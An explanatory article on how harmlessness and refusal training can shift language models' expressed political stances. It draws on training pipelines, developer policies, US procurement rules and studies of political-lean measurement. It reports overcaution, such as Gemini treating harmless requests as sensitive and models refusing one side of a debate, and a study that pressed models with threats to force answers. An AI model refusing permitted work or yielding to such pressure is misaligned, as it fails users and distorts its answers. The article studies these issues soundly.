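# Political and ideological side effects of harmlessness and refusal training

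## How models are trained to be harmless, and where politics can enter

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous sample of human writing. The sample includes abuse, propaganda and instructions for crimes, and the model can reproduce any of these on request. Developers therefore add harmlessness training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and rewards it for harmless answers. Many also filter the sample before the model learns from it. A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a task, so a reply that writes only half of a requested speech counts as one.

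This training may also change the positions that models take on politics. A contested issue is one on which large parts of the public disagree for reasons of value as well as fact, such as abortion or immigration. A model's expressed stance is the position its output takes on such an issue. The term describes only the output, not any beliefs the model may have. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of whether to stop immigration as an example. An answer can support immigration, oppose it or stay neutral, whereas a question about the current immigration rate calls for a fact. Developers call for some changes in stance in their written policies. Other changes follow from the aim of avoiding harm, and still others are accidents of data or method.

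Political lean in language models has become a more pressing issue as the number of users has grown. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, refers to hundreds of millions of people who use these models every day. A lean too slight for any one of them to notice would recur across all of their conversations, and it would come from a handful of companies. It could also appear in answers to questions that aren't about parties or elections. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a question about putting economic growth ahead of climate action can draw an answer that subtly favours one set of values.

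"Left" and "right" in this research mostly mean the two sides of politics in the United States. Tam, for instance, uses tweets by Democratic and Republican members of Congress as the reference for each side. Other researchers define the sides by positions, counting support for abortion access, gun control, easier immigration and more regulation of business as left, and opposition to them as right. These groupings fit other countries poorly. Many European conservatives support public health insurance, and many voters everywhere are left on economics and right on religion or the family. Bhatia and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only support, neutrality or opposition on each topic, with questions drawn from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Most studies do not, so a report that a model "leans left" usually means that its answers are closer to those of American Democrats than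 to those of American Republicans. Such a report is weak evidence of where the same answers would fall in India or Sweden.

### From web pages to a base model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI trained its model Beam from start to finish, which makes Beam a convenient example. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages and removed exact copies, leaving 97 billion documents. Excluding a separate non-English portion, these contained about 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Engineers then halved the total by removing near-copies, and reduced it to 19.5 trillion by applying rules about features such as document length. Finally, they used classifiers that score the quality of writing to remove half of what remained, leaving 9.7 trillion.

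Reflection also removed "not safe for work" material and personal information. Many developers remove the first kind with a toxicity filter, a word list or classifier that removes text judged abusive or obscene. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for cleaning the data used in later stages of training, shows how this usually works. A classifier scores each piece of text for six kinds of toxicity. In the sample configuration, the toolkit keeps text whose highest score is below 0.1 and removes text whose highest score is above 0.5. It can send anything in between to a language model for a second check.

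The model then learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Beam went through 23.8 trillion tokens this way, some of them more than once. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It might follow a question about the minimum wage with an answer, a second question or an angry newspaper column, depending on what tends to come after such a question on the web.

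The line between base model and assistant has blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are public. After the main training run on web text and other documents, the base models go through a middle stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately includes instructions with answers and worked reasoning. The models are still trained to predict text, but some of that text already looks like an assistant's work. This complicates comparisons that credit the whole difference between a base model and its finished version to the later stages.

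### From base model to assistant

Everything after this point is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training raises the probability π(y | x) that the model gives to the response by minimising the average of −log π(y | x). The formula treats every token of the response alike, so if an example answer contains an opinion, a tone or a habit of hedging, the model learns that together with the facts. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, this stage has 2.1 million examples. CoCoNot, one of its safety collections, supplies about 11,000 of them.

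Imitation shows a model what to do and leaves out what to avoid. Preference optimization adds the contrast, training the model to favour answers judged better over answers judged worse. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the version that much later work builds on. They asked paid workers to provoke an Anthropic model into bad behaviour, for instance by seeking its help with a bank robbery. At each turn the workers saw two answers and marked the more harmful one. A training item from such a conversation might consist of the following:

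- **Prompt:** a request for a plan to rob a bank.
- **Rejected answer:** advice on choosing a quiet branch and watching the guards.
- **Preferred refusal:** "I can't help plan a robbery. If money is the problem, I can help you look for emergency support."

The core dataset held about 42,000 comparisons of this kind, next to 44,000 in which workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers.

Developers can use the pairs in two main ways. The older way starts by training a separate reward model to score answers in place of human judges. It learns scores r such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy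 optimization) adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much from the original model.

The other way, DPO (direct preference optimization), does without the separate scorer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. With π₀ for the starting model, σ for the S-shaped function in the previous formula and β for a constant that sets the strength of the pull, DPO minimises the average of

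−log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

Here too the judgement of "better" comes from outside the mathematics, from whoever or whatever labelled the pairs.

According to Tam, the mix of training methods has changed. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which many political studies use, with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning, largely for tasks with a checkable outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. Politics has little direct way into this kind of training, because no one has to rate an opinion. Harmlessness has no such test, so developers still have to supply a judgement about what counts as harmful.

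### What counts as harmless

Assistants are usually trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Bai and colleagues are commonly cited for these three aims, but *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set them out a few months earlier. Helpfulness means making a real attempt at the task. Honesty means giving accurate information and expressing the right amount of doubt. Harmlessness includes refusing to assist with dangerous acts, such as bombings or bank robberies, and being neither offensive nor discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias". Avoiding offense and discrimination raises many more political questions than refusing to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that people and cultures differ on what is harmful, and left whoever deploys the system responsible for defining it.

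Bai and colleagues also left the definition open, letting their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected separate data for each because the two aims often conflict, since refusing to answer is the safest response to almost any request. The researchers paid less attention to honesty. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check facts.

Current practice relies more on written rules and less on raters' intuitions. This shift began with *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper in which Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful outputs. The model first revised its own answers, then learned by reinforcement from an AI's evaluations of its answers.

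Reflection trains Beam for safety in several stages. A model receives the company's safety policy and a request, then writes several candidate answers with the reasoning behind them. An AI judge discards candidates that comply with a harmful request or refuse a benign one. A second model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it reads as general reflection on safety rather than a recital of the policy. Reflection then trains Beam on these examples without the policy in the prompt, so Beam has to produce the reasoning itself. These safety examples make up only 1.6 percent of the data at that stage. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge fails the model for either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Reflection does all of this on a copy of Beam devoted to safety and alignment, then trains one model to combine that copy's behaviour with the skills of another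 copy trained for coding and reasoning.

### Four places where a tilt could enter

Training could introduce a political tilt at four points without anyone intending it: the filter, the example answers, the reward scores and the refusal boundary. None of these steps guarantees a political effect.

A toxicity filter can remove more text from one side of a political dispute than from the other. If one side of an argument about immigration swears more, or uses more words that the classifier associates with abuse, the filter will remove more of that side's text, possibly including calm statements of the same view. *CuratorKIT* recommends a looser threshold for clinical, legal and social science text, because a discussion of a sensitive subject can score as doubtful without being toxic. Some developers treat politics itself as unsafe. The safety filter in *JT-Safe* (2025), part of a pipeline built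 for Chinese, English and other languages, removes political material along with pornography and illegal content.

Choices unrelated to safety also affect how much political text a model is trained on, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the toxicity filter. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics". To set each topic's share, they trained many small models on different mixtures and compared their scores on tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. The best mixture had a much larger share of science and software, and the share of political writing was a by-product of the search.

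A model trained on example answers can also learn political content that accompanies a refusal. Suppose that an example declines to write a slur against immigrants and adds a sentence about how much immigrants contribute to the economy. SFT teaches the added sentence as thoroughly as the refusal. Training on reasons could increase this risk, since a general principle about protecting vulnerable groups applies to many more questions than the request that prompted it. The first judge in Reflection's procedure sorts candidates by whether they comply or refuse, so a political assumption in the reasoning of a correct refusal would not be grounds for rejection on that criterion.

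Reward scores reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons. At an early point in the project of Bai and colleagues, about 20 people, all based in the United States, supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers vetted workers mainly for writing quality and did not screen them for agreement about harm; workers and researchers later agreed on only about 63 percent of a sample of comparisons. Asked in one published example whether two men should be allowed to marry, the trained model disclaimed any personal opinion, then answered yes under American law and cited majority support among Americans. Bai and colleagues suspected that the American focus came from training in English by US-based workers. *Suan* (2026) still uses 50,000 of the roughly 160,000 comparisons in their public dataset. Replacing the workers with an AI judge substitutes the judge's preferences for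 theirs, and a reward model can have political biases that its makers never looked for.

The refusal boundary is the line between requests that a model should answer and requests that it should decline. In the reinforcement stage of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the judge scores an answer according to whether the request counts as harmless or harmful, and the training mix contains five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A request for help with a bank robbery is easy to label, but a request for a joke about a religion, a speech against transgender athletes in women's sport, or a polemic that calls the police racist is much harder. A policy against demeaning people for their origin or beliefs can be worded neutrally and still affect the two political sides unequally, because they ask for different things. For example, a request for a speech in favour of closing the border may well fall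 nearer to the line than a request for one in favour of opening it, even if the policy never mentions borders.

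## Intended, entailed and incidental shifts

Suppose a model writes a speech in favor of opening the border but declines to write one in favor of closing it. Whether this is a fault depends on what caused the difference. The developer may have intended it, any harmless model might have to behave this way, or the training data may have contained many refusals of one kind of speech and few of the other.

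A shift is the difference between the stance that a model expresses after harmlessness training and the stance that the same model would have expressed without it. It can have three origins:

- An *intended shift* is a change that the developer's written policy calls for.
- An *entailed shift* is a change that follows from the goal of avoiding harm, whether or not anyone wrote it down.
- An *incidental shift* is a change that neither the policy nor the goal requires and that different data or methods would have avoided.

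Intended and entailed shifts can overlap, since a developer may specify a shift that the goal would have required anyway. The labels describe only how a shift arose, so an intended shift can still be a bad idea and an incidental one can be trivial.

Entailment is the most demanding of the three claims. A leftward shift on an issue is entailed only if every training method that would reduce a model's harmful output to some agreed level would also move the model left of where it would be without the training. A single method that reaches that level without the shift refutes the claim. A shift can also be partly entailed. If the smallest shift among methods that reach the agreed level is 2 points on a 100-point scale and the developer's method moves the model 7, then 5 of the points are incidental unless the policy called for them.

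Whether a political shift is entailed depends largely on what the goal includes. A ban on helping with bombings entails almost nothing about politics, while the broader goal of Askell and colleagues, which covers offence and discrimination, could entail much more. When a policy is vague, almost any outcome can pass for what the developer meant. A reasonable test is whether someone who had never used the model could predict the direction of the shift from the text of the policy.

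### What developers have written down

Examining a finished model is not a reliable way to tell whether its developer intended a political shift. A company that wanted its model to favour gun control and a company whose raters happened to favour it could end up with much the same model. Evidence of intention therefore has to come from documents and public statements.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept a stronger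 default that the model approach questions objectively. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Under this rule, a self-described socialist and a self-described conservative should get much the same account of the minimum wage, and either could get a partisan speech by asking for one.

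The revised Model Spec has new headings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" prohibitions unchanged. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is therefore still useful for detail. It ranks every instruction by authority, from root rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, down to guidelines, which context alone can override. OpenAI uses political debate to explain why it writes defaults. Without one, a model would have to work out on the spot how to combine a neutral stance with helping a user explore ideas freely. Under a root rule on fairness, the model should apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations, so a proof of Pythagoras' theorem should get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria.

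OpenAI also presented one chapter of its 2025 Model Spec as a complete account of the reasons for which its models should refuse, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). A refusal that fits none of those reasons can therefore be classed as unintended. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that it does not train models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, because doing so would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It added that the Spec contains commitments about what the company aims for in training, as well as about behaviour that outsiders can measure.

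If OpenAI's stated aims are sincere, it does not want its models to favor any particular position on abortion, immigration or taxes, and a lean in their answers to neutral questions would be unintended. These statements are limited evidence, however, because a company has reasons to publish attractive aims, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Changes in wording also reveal little about how a company trained its models. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reported that OpenAI had cut the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a paper on economic policy. A spokesperson called this streamlining and said that other documents, including the Model Spec, still covered objectivity.

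Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision, if anything, widened this contrast. On politics, however, the two companies want similar things. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. Claude should by default keep its opinions on contested questions to itself, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic compares the role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

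Other political shifts are deliberate. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) gives several examples. Chinese rules enacted in August 2023 require generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. The regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the model's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann's main point is that the training methods other developers use to suppress bomb recipes also work for whatever values a model's owner chooses.

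They also describe a case that is harder to classify. Western models censor themselves to some degree when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so heavily influenced the text available for training. Beijing may be pleased with that result, but the Western developers never asked for it. Relative to their policies the change is incidental, even though someone further up the line wanted the text to look as it does. (It also comes from the original web text, so a study that credited it to harmlessness training would be mistaken.)

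### What the US government asks for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

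That clause covers only what a developer "intentionally" encodes, so a developer whose raters accidentally biased a model seems to satisfy it. The model might still fail the requirement to be a neutral tool, which does not mention intention. Vendors can meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgements by publishing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluation results. An open policy is therefore safer for them than a hidden one, even when both shift the model in the same direction.

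The order could also produce an intended shift. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how far systemic racism explains differences between groups. A developer that trained a model to avoid the concept in order to win federal contracts would be deliberately moving the model to the right in the name of neutrality. Ball and Hackemann count the Trump administration's pressure to remove instructions about diversity among government attempts to steer models.

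On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) keeps the ban on ideological dogmas but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased output. Where the use warrants it, they may also ask what the vendor's safety filters restrict and how the model did in tests with paired prompts on political topics, among other things. Those optional items are the ones that could reveal a tilt from harmlessness training. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and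 the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The order remained in force in the autumn of 2026, though agencies applied it with varying firmness. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported a memorandum of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language for military buyers to adapt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, had softened its terms. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgements, but requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report any change that materially increases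 bias within seven days. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but formal rulemaking has yet to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The GSA clause therefore gives less weight than the order to a contractor's intention and more to the model's measured output.

### Hard cases

If a user tells a model that the measles vaccine causes autism and the model corrects the claim, it has not taken a side on a contested issue, because the claim is false. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and the US government's principle of truth-seeking all call for the correction. A questionnaire that scores distrust of vaccines as right-wing would still record a shift to the left. Training on thousands of such corrections might also lead the model to favour school vaccination requirements, which are contested. That further shift would be incidental,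 because neither honesty nor any of these policies calls for it.

When a model declines to write a slur about immigrants, the refusal is intended under OpenAI's policy, because the February 2025 Model Spec has a rule against hateful content, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Any goal broad enough to cover abuse also entails the refusal. The refusal alone does not change the model's stance on immigration, provided that the model will still write a calm case for issuing fewer visas. The stance begins to shift if the model won't write that case, or if it adds a paragraph praising immigration to every refusal. If the model refuses slurs against one group but writes them against another, the difference conflicts with OpenAI's own rule about equal standards.

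An essay in favour of mass deportation is a harder case, because people who agree about avoiding harm can disagree about whether writing it contributes to harm. One rater might reason that deporting millions of people would cause great suffering and that a persuasive essay makes this more likely. Another might answer that writing an essay does not deport anyone, and that Donald Trump won the 2024 election on a platform that included this policy. OpenAI's policy favours writing the essay, since the user has explicitly asked for a perspective. Its red lines do rule out help with persecution and crimes against humanity, which would cover a plan to expel citizens because of their ancestry. A rater or a classifier could plausibly stretch that prohibition to cover the enforcement of immigration law.

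The goal of avoiding harm could still entail refusing to argue for deportation if it meant that a model must never argue for a policy that has many victims. The model would then also have to decline essays in favour of wars, shorter prison sentences and, as opponents of abortion see it, legal abortion. No major developer has adopted a goal like that. Under the goals developers have adopted, a model that refuses to argue for deportation but argues for an amnesty shows an incidental shift. A model that refused both would be less useful, but it would not have shifted towards either side.

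One-sided answers about taxes are the clearest case of an incidental shift. A model asked whether the top rate of income tax should rise might give only the arguments in favor. None of the policies described above prescribes this, and reading the arguments on both sides harms nobody.

The best-known dispute about intention concerns Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that it drew popes, Vikings and the American founders with the wrong race or sex, and that it sometimes refused to draw white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post on 23 February that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see the same ethnicity every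 time. He said the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had separately become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. He wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group or to produce inaccurate historical images.

If that account is right, the same tuning produced an intended shift on everyday requests and an incidental one on historical requests, while the refusals were incidental throughout. The 2025 federal order, which does not name the model, instead attributes the historical errors to training "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". In both accounts the developer wanted diversity, but they differ on whether it knowingly gave up accuracy to get it. Google had a motive to call the errors unintended, but it had nothing to gain from inaccurate pictures of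 popes, and it withdrew the feature at once. A policy written before the launch would be better evidence of what Google intended than the explanation it gave afterwards.

### Hagendorff's argument that a left lean is inevitable

These classifications assume that a harmless model could, at least in principle, stay where it was on contested issues. Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, thinks that it could not. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean many studies have found is a predictable result of successful training. Researchers who call it a defect are therefore, in his view, arguing against alignment, the effort to make models behave in line with human values. The argument runs roughly as follows:

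1. Developers train models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding harm and unfairness.
2. These are the values that the left stresses. The right also stresses loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers leave out.
3. Developers train models to be honest, which in practice means following the best evidence or expert consensus. The right rejects that consensus more often.
4. A model that is both harmless and honest must therefore lean left.

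Much of this draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed in the 2000s. According to an early version of the theory, moral judgements rest on five distinct concerns: care (the avoidance of harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys that Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009, American liberals rated care and fairness as far more relevant to right and wrong than the other three, while conservatives weighted the five more evenly. Conservatives still treated care and fairness as important.

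Hagendorff grants that many studies of political lean use poor methods, especially those built on questionnaires, and that models lean left on some topics and right on others. He relies instead on the number of studies that agree. He also accepts that morality has no ground truth and that developers might approximate neutrality. He still concludes that harmless and honest models *must* lean left. This is a claim of entailment, so a single harmless and honest model without the lean would refute it.

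The premise about harmlessness fits the developers' documents only in part. OpenAI calls helping people pursue what matters to them the "foundation" of its approach, which favours writing what the user asks for. Harmlessness in these documents also mostly concerns the model's own conduct, such as whether it assists with a crime or abuses someone, while Hagendorff's evidence is largely about the conduct of governments. He cites research linking left-leaning governments to lower military spending and reduced inequality, and liberal policies in the United States to longer lives. These findings are correlations, and he hedges some of them. Even if they were all causal, they would bear on which party to vote for, and someone can avoid harming others in their own conduct while voting for either party.

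The best reply is that a model may not keep the two apart as a doctor does. After thousands of training examples in which avoiding harm takes priority, it may apply the same priority to questions about defence budgets. This is quite possible, but the shift would then result from how a particular kind of training generalises. It would be incidental, because a developer could remove it by adding examples that teach the distinction.

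A concern with harm also has no political direction until someone decides who the victims are. Opponents of abortion hold that it kills a child. Supporters of long prison sentences have in mind the people a released offender might attack. A developer who counted the unborn as people could pursue harmlessness with the same methods and produce a model that leans right on abortion. Hagendorff can answer that real developers don't choose their list of harms from scratch, but take their idea of harm from a human-rights consensus about dignity, safety and fairness that modern liberal democracies aspire to. This is a plausible description of the companies, but it traces the lean to the people who drew up the list, and other people could draw it up differently. Counting only the harms that everyone recognises wouldn't help either, because that rule gives no answer about abortion and so produces no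 lean.

Fairness is ambiguous in a similar way. Later work on moral foundations separates fairness as equality, which appeals more to the left, from fairness as reward in proportion to effort, which appeals more to the right. Some written rules don't have the political slant that Hagendorff's argument would predict. Under OpenAI's fairness rule, the model should not show preference based on demographic traits when it helps users make decisions, unless the law or context requires it. This is close to the conservative position in the American dispute over affirmative action.

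Hagendorff's argument about the values that developers leave out is stronger. Suppose a model judged policies by adding up scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If it gave the last three no weight, it would tend to side with liberals wherever those three conflicted with care or fairness, even if it applied care and fairness scrupulously. To the objection that this focus is too narrow, Hagendorff answers that current work on alignment does not consider the other values. That is a good reason to expect a lean but a poor reason to call it inevitable, since a developer could add the missing values.

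Whether the model is judging at all also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to explain positions on contested issues by default, and a model can explain why flag burning offends a veteran without being told to honour the flag. But no model can avoid judgement entirely, which counts in Hagendorff's favour. A model has to decide which joke goes too far and which point comes first in a summary, and its developer's written values are likely to prevail in these small decisions. The effect is probably larger for jokes about the sacred than for questions about tariffs.

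The case also rests on average differences between people. In the research Hagendorff cites, liberals score higher on openness to new ideas, tolerate ambiguity better and do better on tests of reflective thinking. He considers these traits ethically advantageous, and they resemble the manner developers want from an assistant. But the inference from traits to political positions is weak. If openness correlated with liberal views at 0.3, for example, it would account for 9 percent of the variation in ideology (0.3 squared), and many open-minded people would still be conservatives. Who tends to hold a view is also poor evidence of whether the view is harmful.

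A defender could point out that models learn from text in which style and opinion are correlated. If liberals write a disproportionate share of the cautious, nuanced prose on the web, then training a model to write cautiously might also make its opinions more liberal. Researchers can test this. The shift would still be incidental, because careful conservative prose exists and a developer could include more of it in the training data.

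The premise about honesty holds up best. Hagendorff cites a finding by Fulay and colleagues (2024) that training models to be more truthful on factual questions makes them lean further left. He also notes that denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right. An honest model has to contradict people who hold those views, however it is trained. If a test counts the contradiction as a political stance, that part of the lean is entailed.

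Evidence about the far right does not apply to a conservative who accepts the science and wants lower spending. Expert opinion also contradicts some views that are common on the left. Most economists think that rent control makes housing scarcer, and nuclear power has a better safety record than many environmentalists suppose. The facts also often leave the contested issue open, since two people can agree that human activity warms the planet and still disagree about who should pay to stop it. In the United States today, the right probably rejects more of the science than the left does, so an honest model will probably still lean slightly left on average. But the size of that lean depends on how many climate questions a test contains, and its direction depends on where the parties stand at the time.

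Hagendorff also defends the word "must" by arguing that genuine neutrality would amount to moral relativism or indifference to harm. But civil servants keep their views on tax rates to themselves at work, and nobody concludes that they have no views or that they would help someone commit a crime. Some developers evidently believe they can separate political neutrality from indifference to harm. Hagendorff quotes Meta's 2025 statement that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that Meta aimed to remove this bias from its Llama models. The statement does not prove that Meta succeeded or that its models stayed equally harmless, but it does show that, for Meta at least, the lean was not an intended shift.

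Taxes are the hardest issue for the argument. Hagendorff could say that redistribution reduces poverty, which is a harm, but an opponent could reply that high taxes also leave people poor by slowing growth. Deciding between them requires estimates of both effects and a view about how to weigh people now against people later, neither of which follows from the instruction to avoid harm. If the argument were the whole explanation, models would lean left on climate change and hardly at all on economic questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Fulay and colleagues found a mixed pattern in reward models, which leaned strongly left on climate but also on labour unions, while the lean on taxes was weak or even reversed.

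## Measuring the stance of a model that may refuse or hedge

Hagendorff's argument relies on the number of studies that have found a left lean, but that number is weaker evidence if the studies share a flaw. Most of them use the same method, which is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and make it pick an answer. Most people who fill in such a questionnaire have some view on each item, but a model with harmlessness training may decline an item or argue both sides. The researcher then has to press it for a choice, score the hedge or leave the item out, and any of these decisions can create an apparent shift or hide a real one.

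### Forced-choice tests

On a forced-choice test, the model must agree, disagree or pick an option. The best-known such test is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent can agree or strongly agree, disagree or strongly disagree, but cannot stay neutral. A website turns the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian.

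The usual criticism of this method goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). Of 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested, three of them versions of GPT, never picked an option. Even the model that answered most often picked none for about a quarter of the propositions.

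In a sample of 100 of these answers, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only 6 declined to answer. But 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, so a researcher who counts partial refusals could report a refusal rate of 95 percent, while one who counts only flat refusals could report 6 percent.

Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still hardly ever chose an answer, the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the threats began, and one Mistral model chose every time. Small changes of wording also affected the scores. Asking that Mistral model how it "perceives" a proposition, rather than for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10. The spread between paraphrases was larger than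 the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website.

Finally, they asked two of the models for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. About two thirds of the changes on the economic scale were from left to right.

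Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on topics such as abortion and immigration. For the seven with open weights, the multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of matched cases. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,000 posts by politicians to a Gemma 3 model and recorded its stance in three ways: five multiple-choice prompts, a reply to the politician and a comment on the post. They dropped the 27 percent of posts on which the multiple-choice prompts gave no clear majority. All three methods produced the same stance on only 48.9 percent of the rest.

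Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but they have to be scored, usually by another model. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three judges. Any two judges agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral in 70 to 78 percent of cases for open-weight models, but in only 40 to 58 percent for the three closed models, which include GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The most likely reason is that the closed models hedge more, and hedged answers are hard to classify. Open-ended testing is still better for most purposes, but it is least reliable for the models trained most heavily to be balanced.

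### One question, asked five ways

The following invented example shows how much the result can depend on the instrument. It uses the same model throughout, and the issue is whether a country should admit fewer immigrants.

| How the issue reaches the model | What the model writes | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigration should fall. Agree or disagree? Answer with one word." | "Disagree" | Left |
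| The same options, with no order to choose | Arguments on both sides and no choice | Invalid |
| A bill to double the refugee quota, yes or no | "No" | Right |
| A role-play in which a friend fears deportation | A promise to help the friend | Strongly left |
| "What are the arguments about immigration levels?" | Arguments on both sides | Balanced |

These outputs do not contradict one another, since someone could oppose a cut in immigration, oppose doubling the refugee quota and help a friend. But a researcher who used only the first prompt would call the model partisan, and one who used only the last would call it neutral.

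Forced choice can also magnify a faint preference. Many researchers run these tests at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model always outputs its most probable next token. If the model gives "disagree" a probability of 55 percent and "agree" 45 percent, it will write "disagree" every time. If it leaned left by the same margin on every item of a 100-item test, it would score 100 percent left. In free text, a model this evenly split would probably write a paragraph for each side.

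### A Swiss questionnaire and Swiss ballots

Voting-advice questionnaires are better forced-choice tests, because they ask about real policies and real politicians answer them too. The Swiss service Smartvote matches voters to candidates using 75 questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave the questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. It also asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the official booklets that Swiss voters receive. Eight of the nine answered often enough to analyse.

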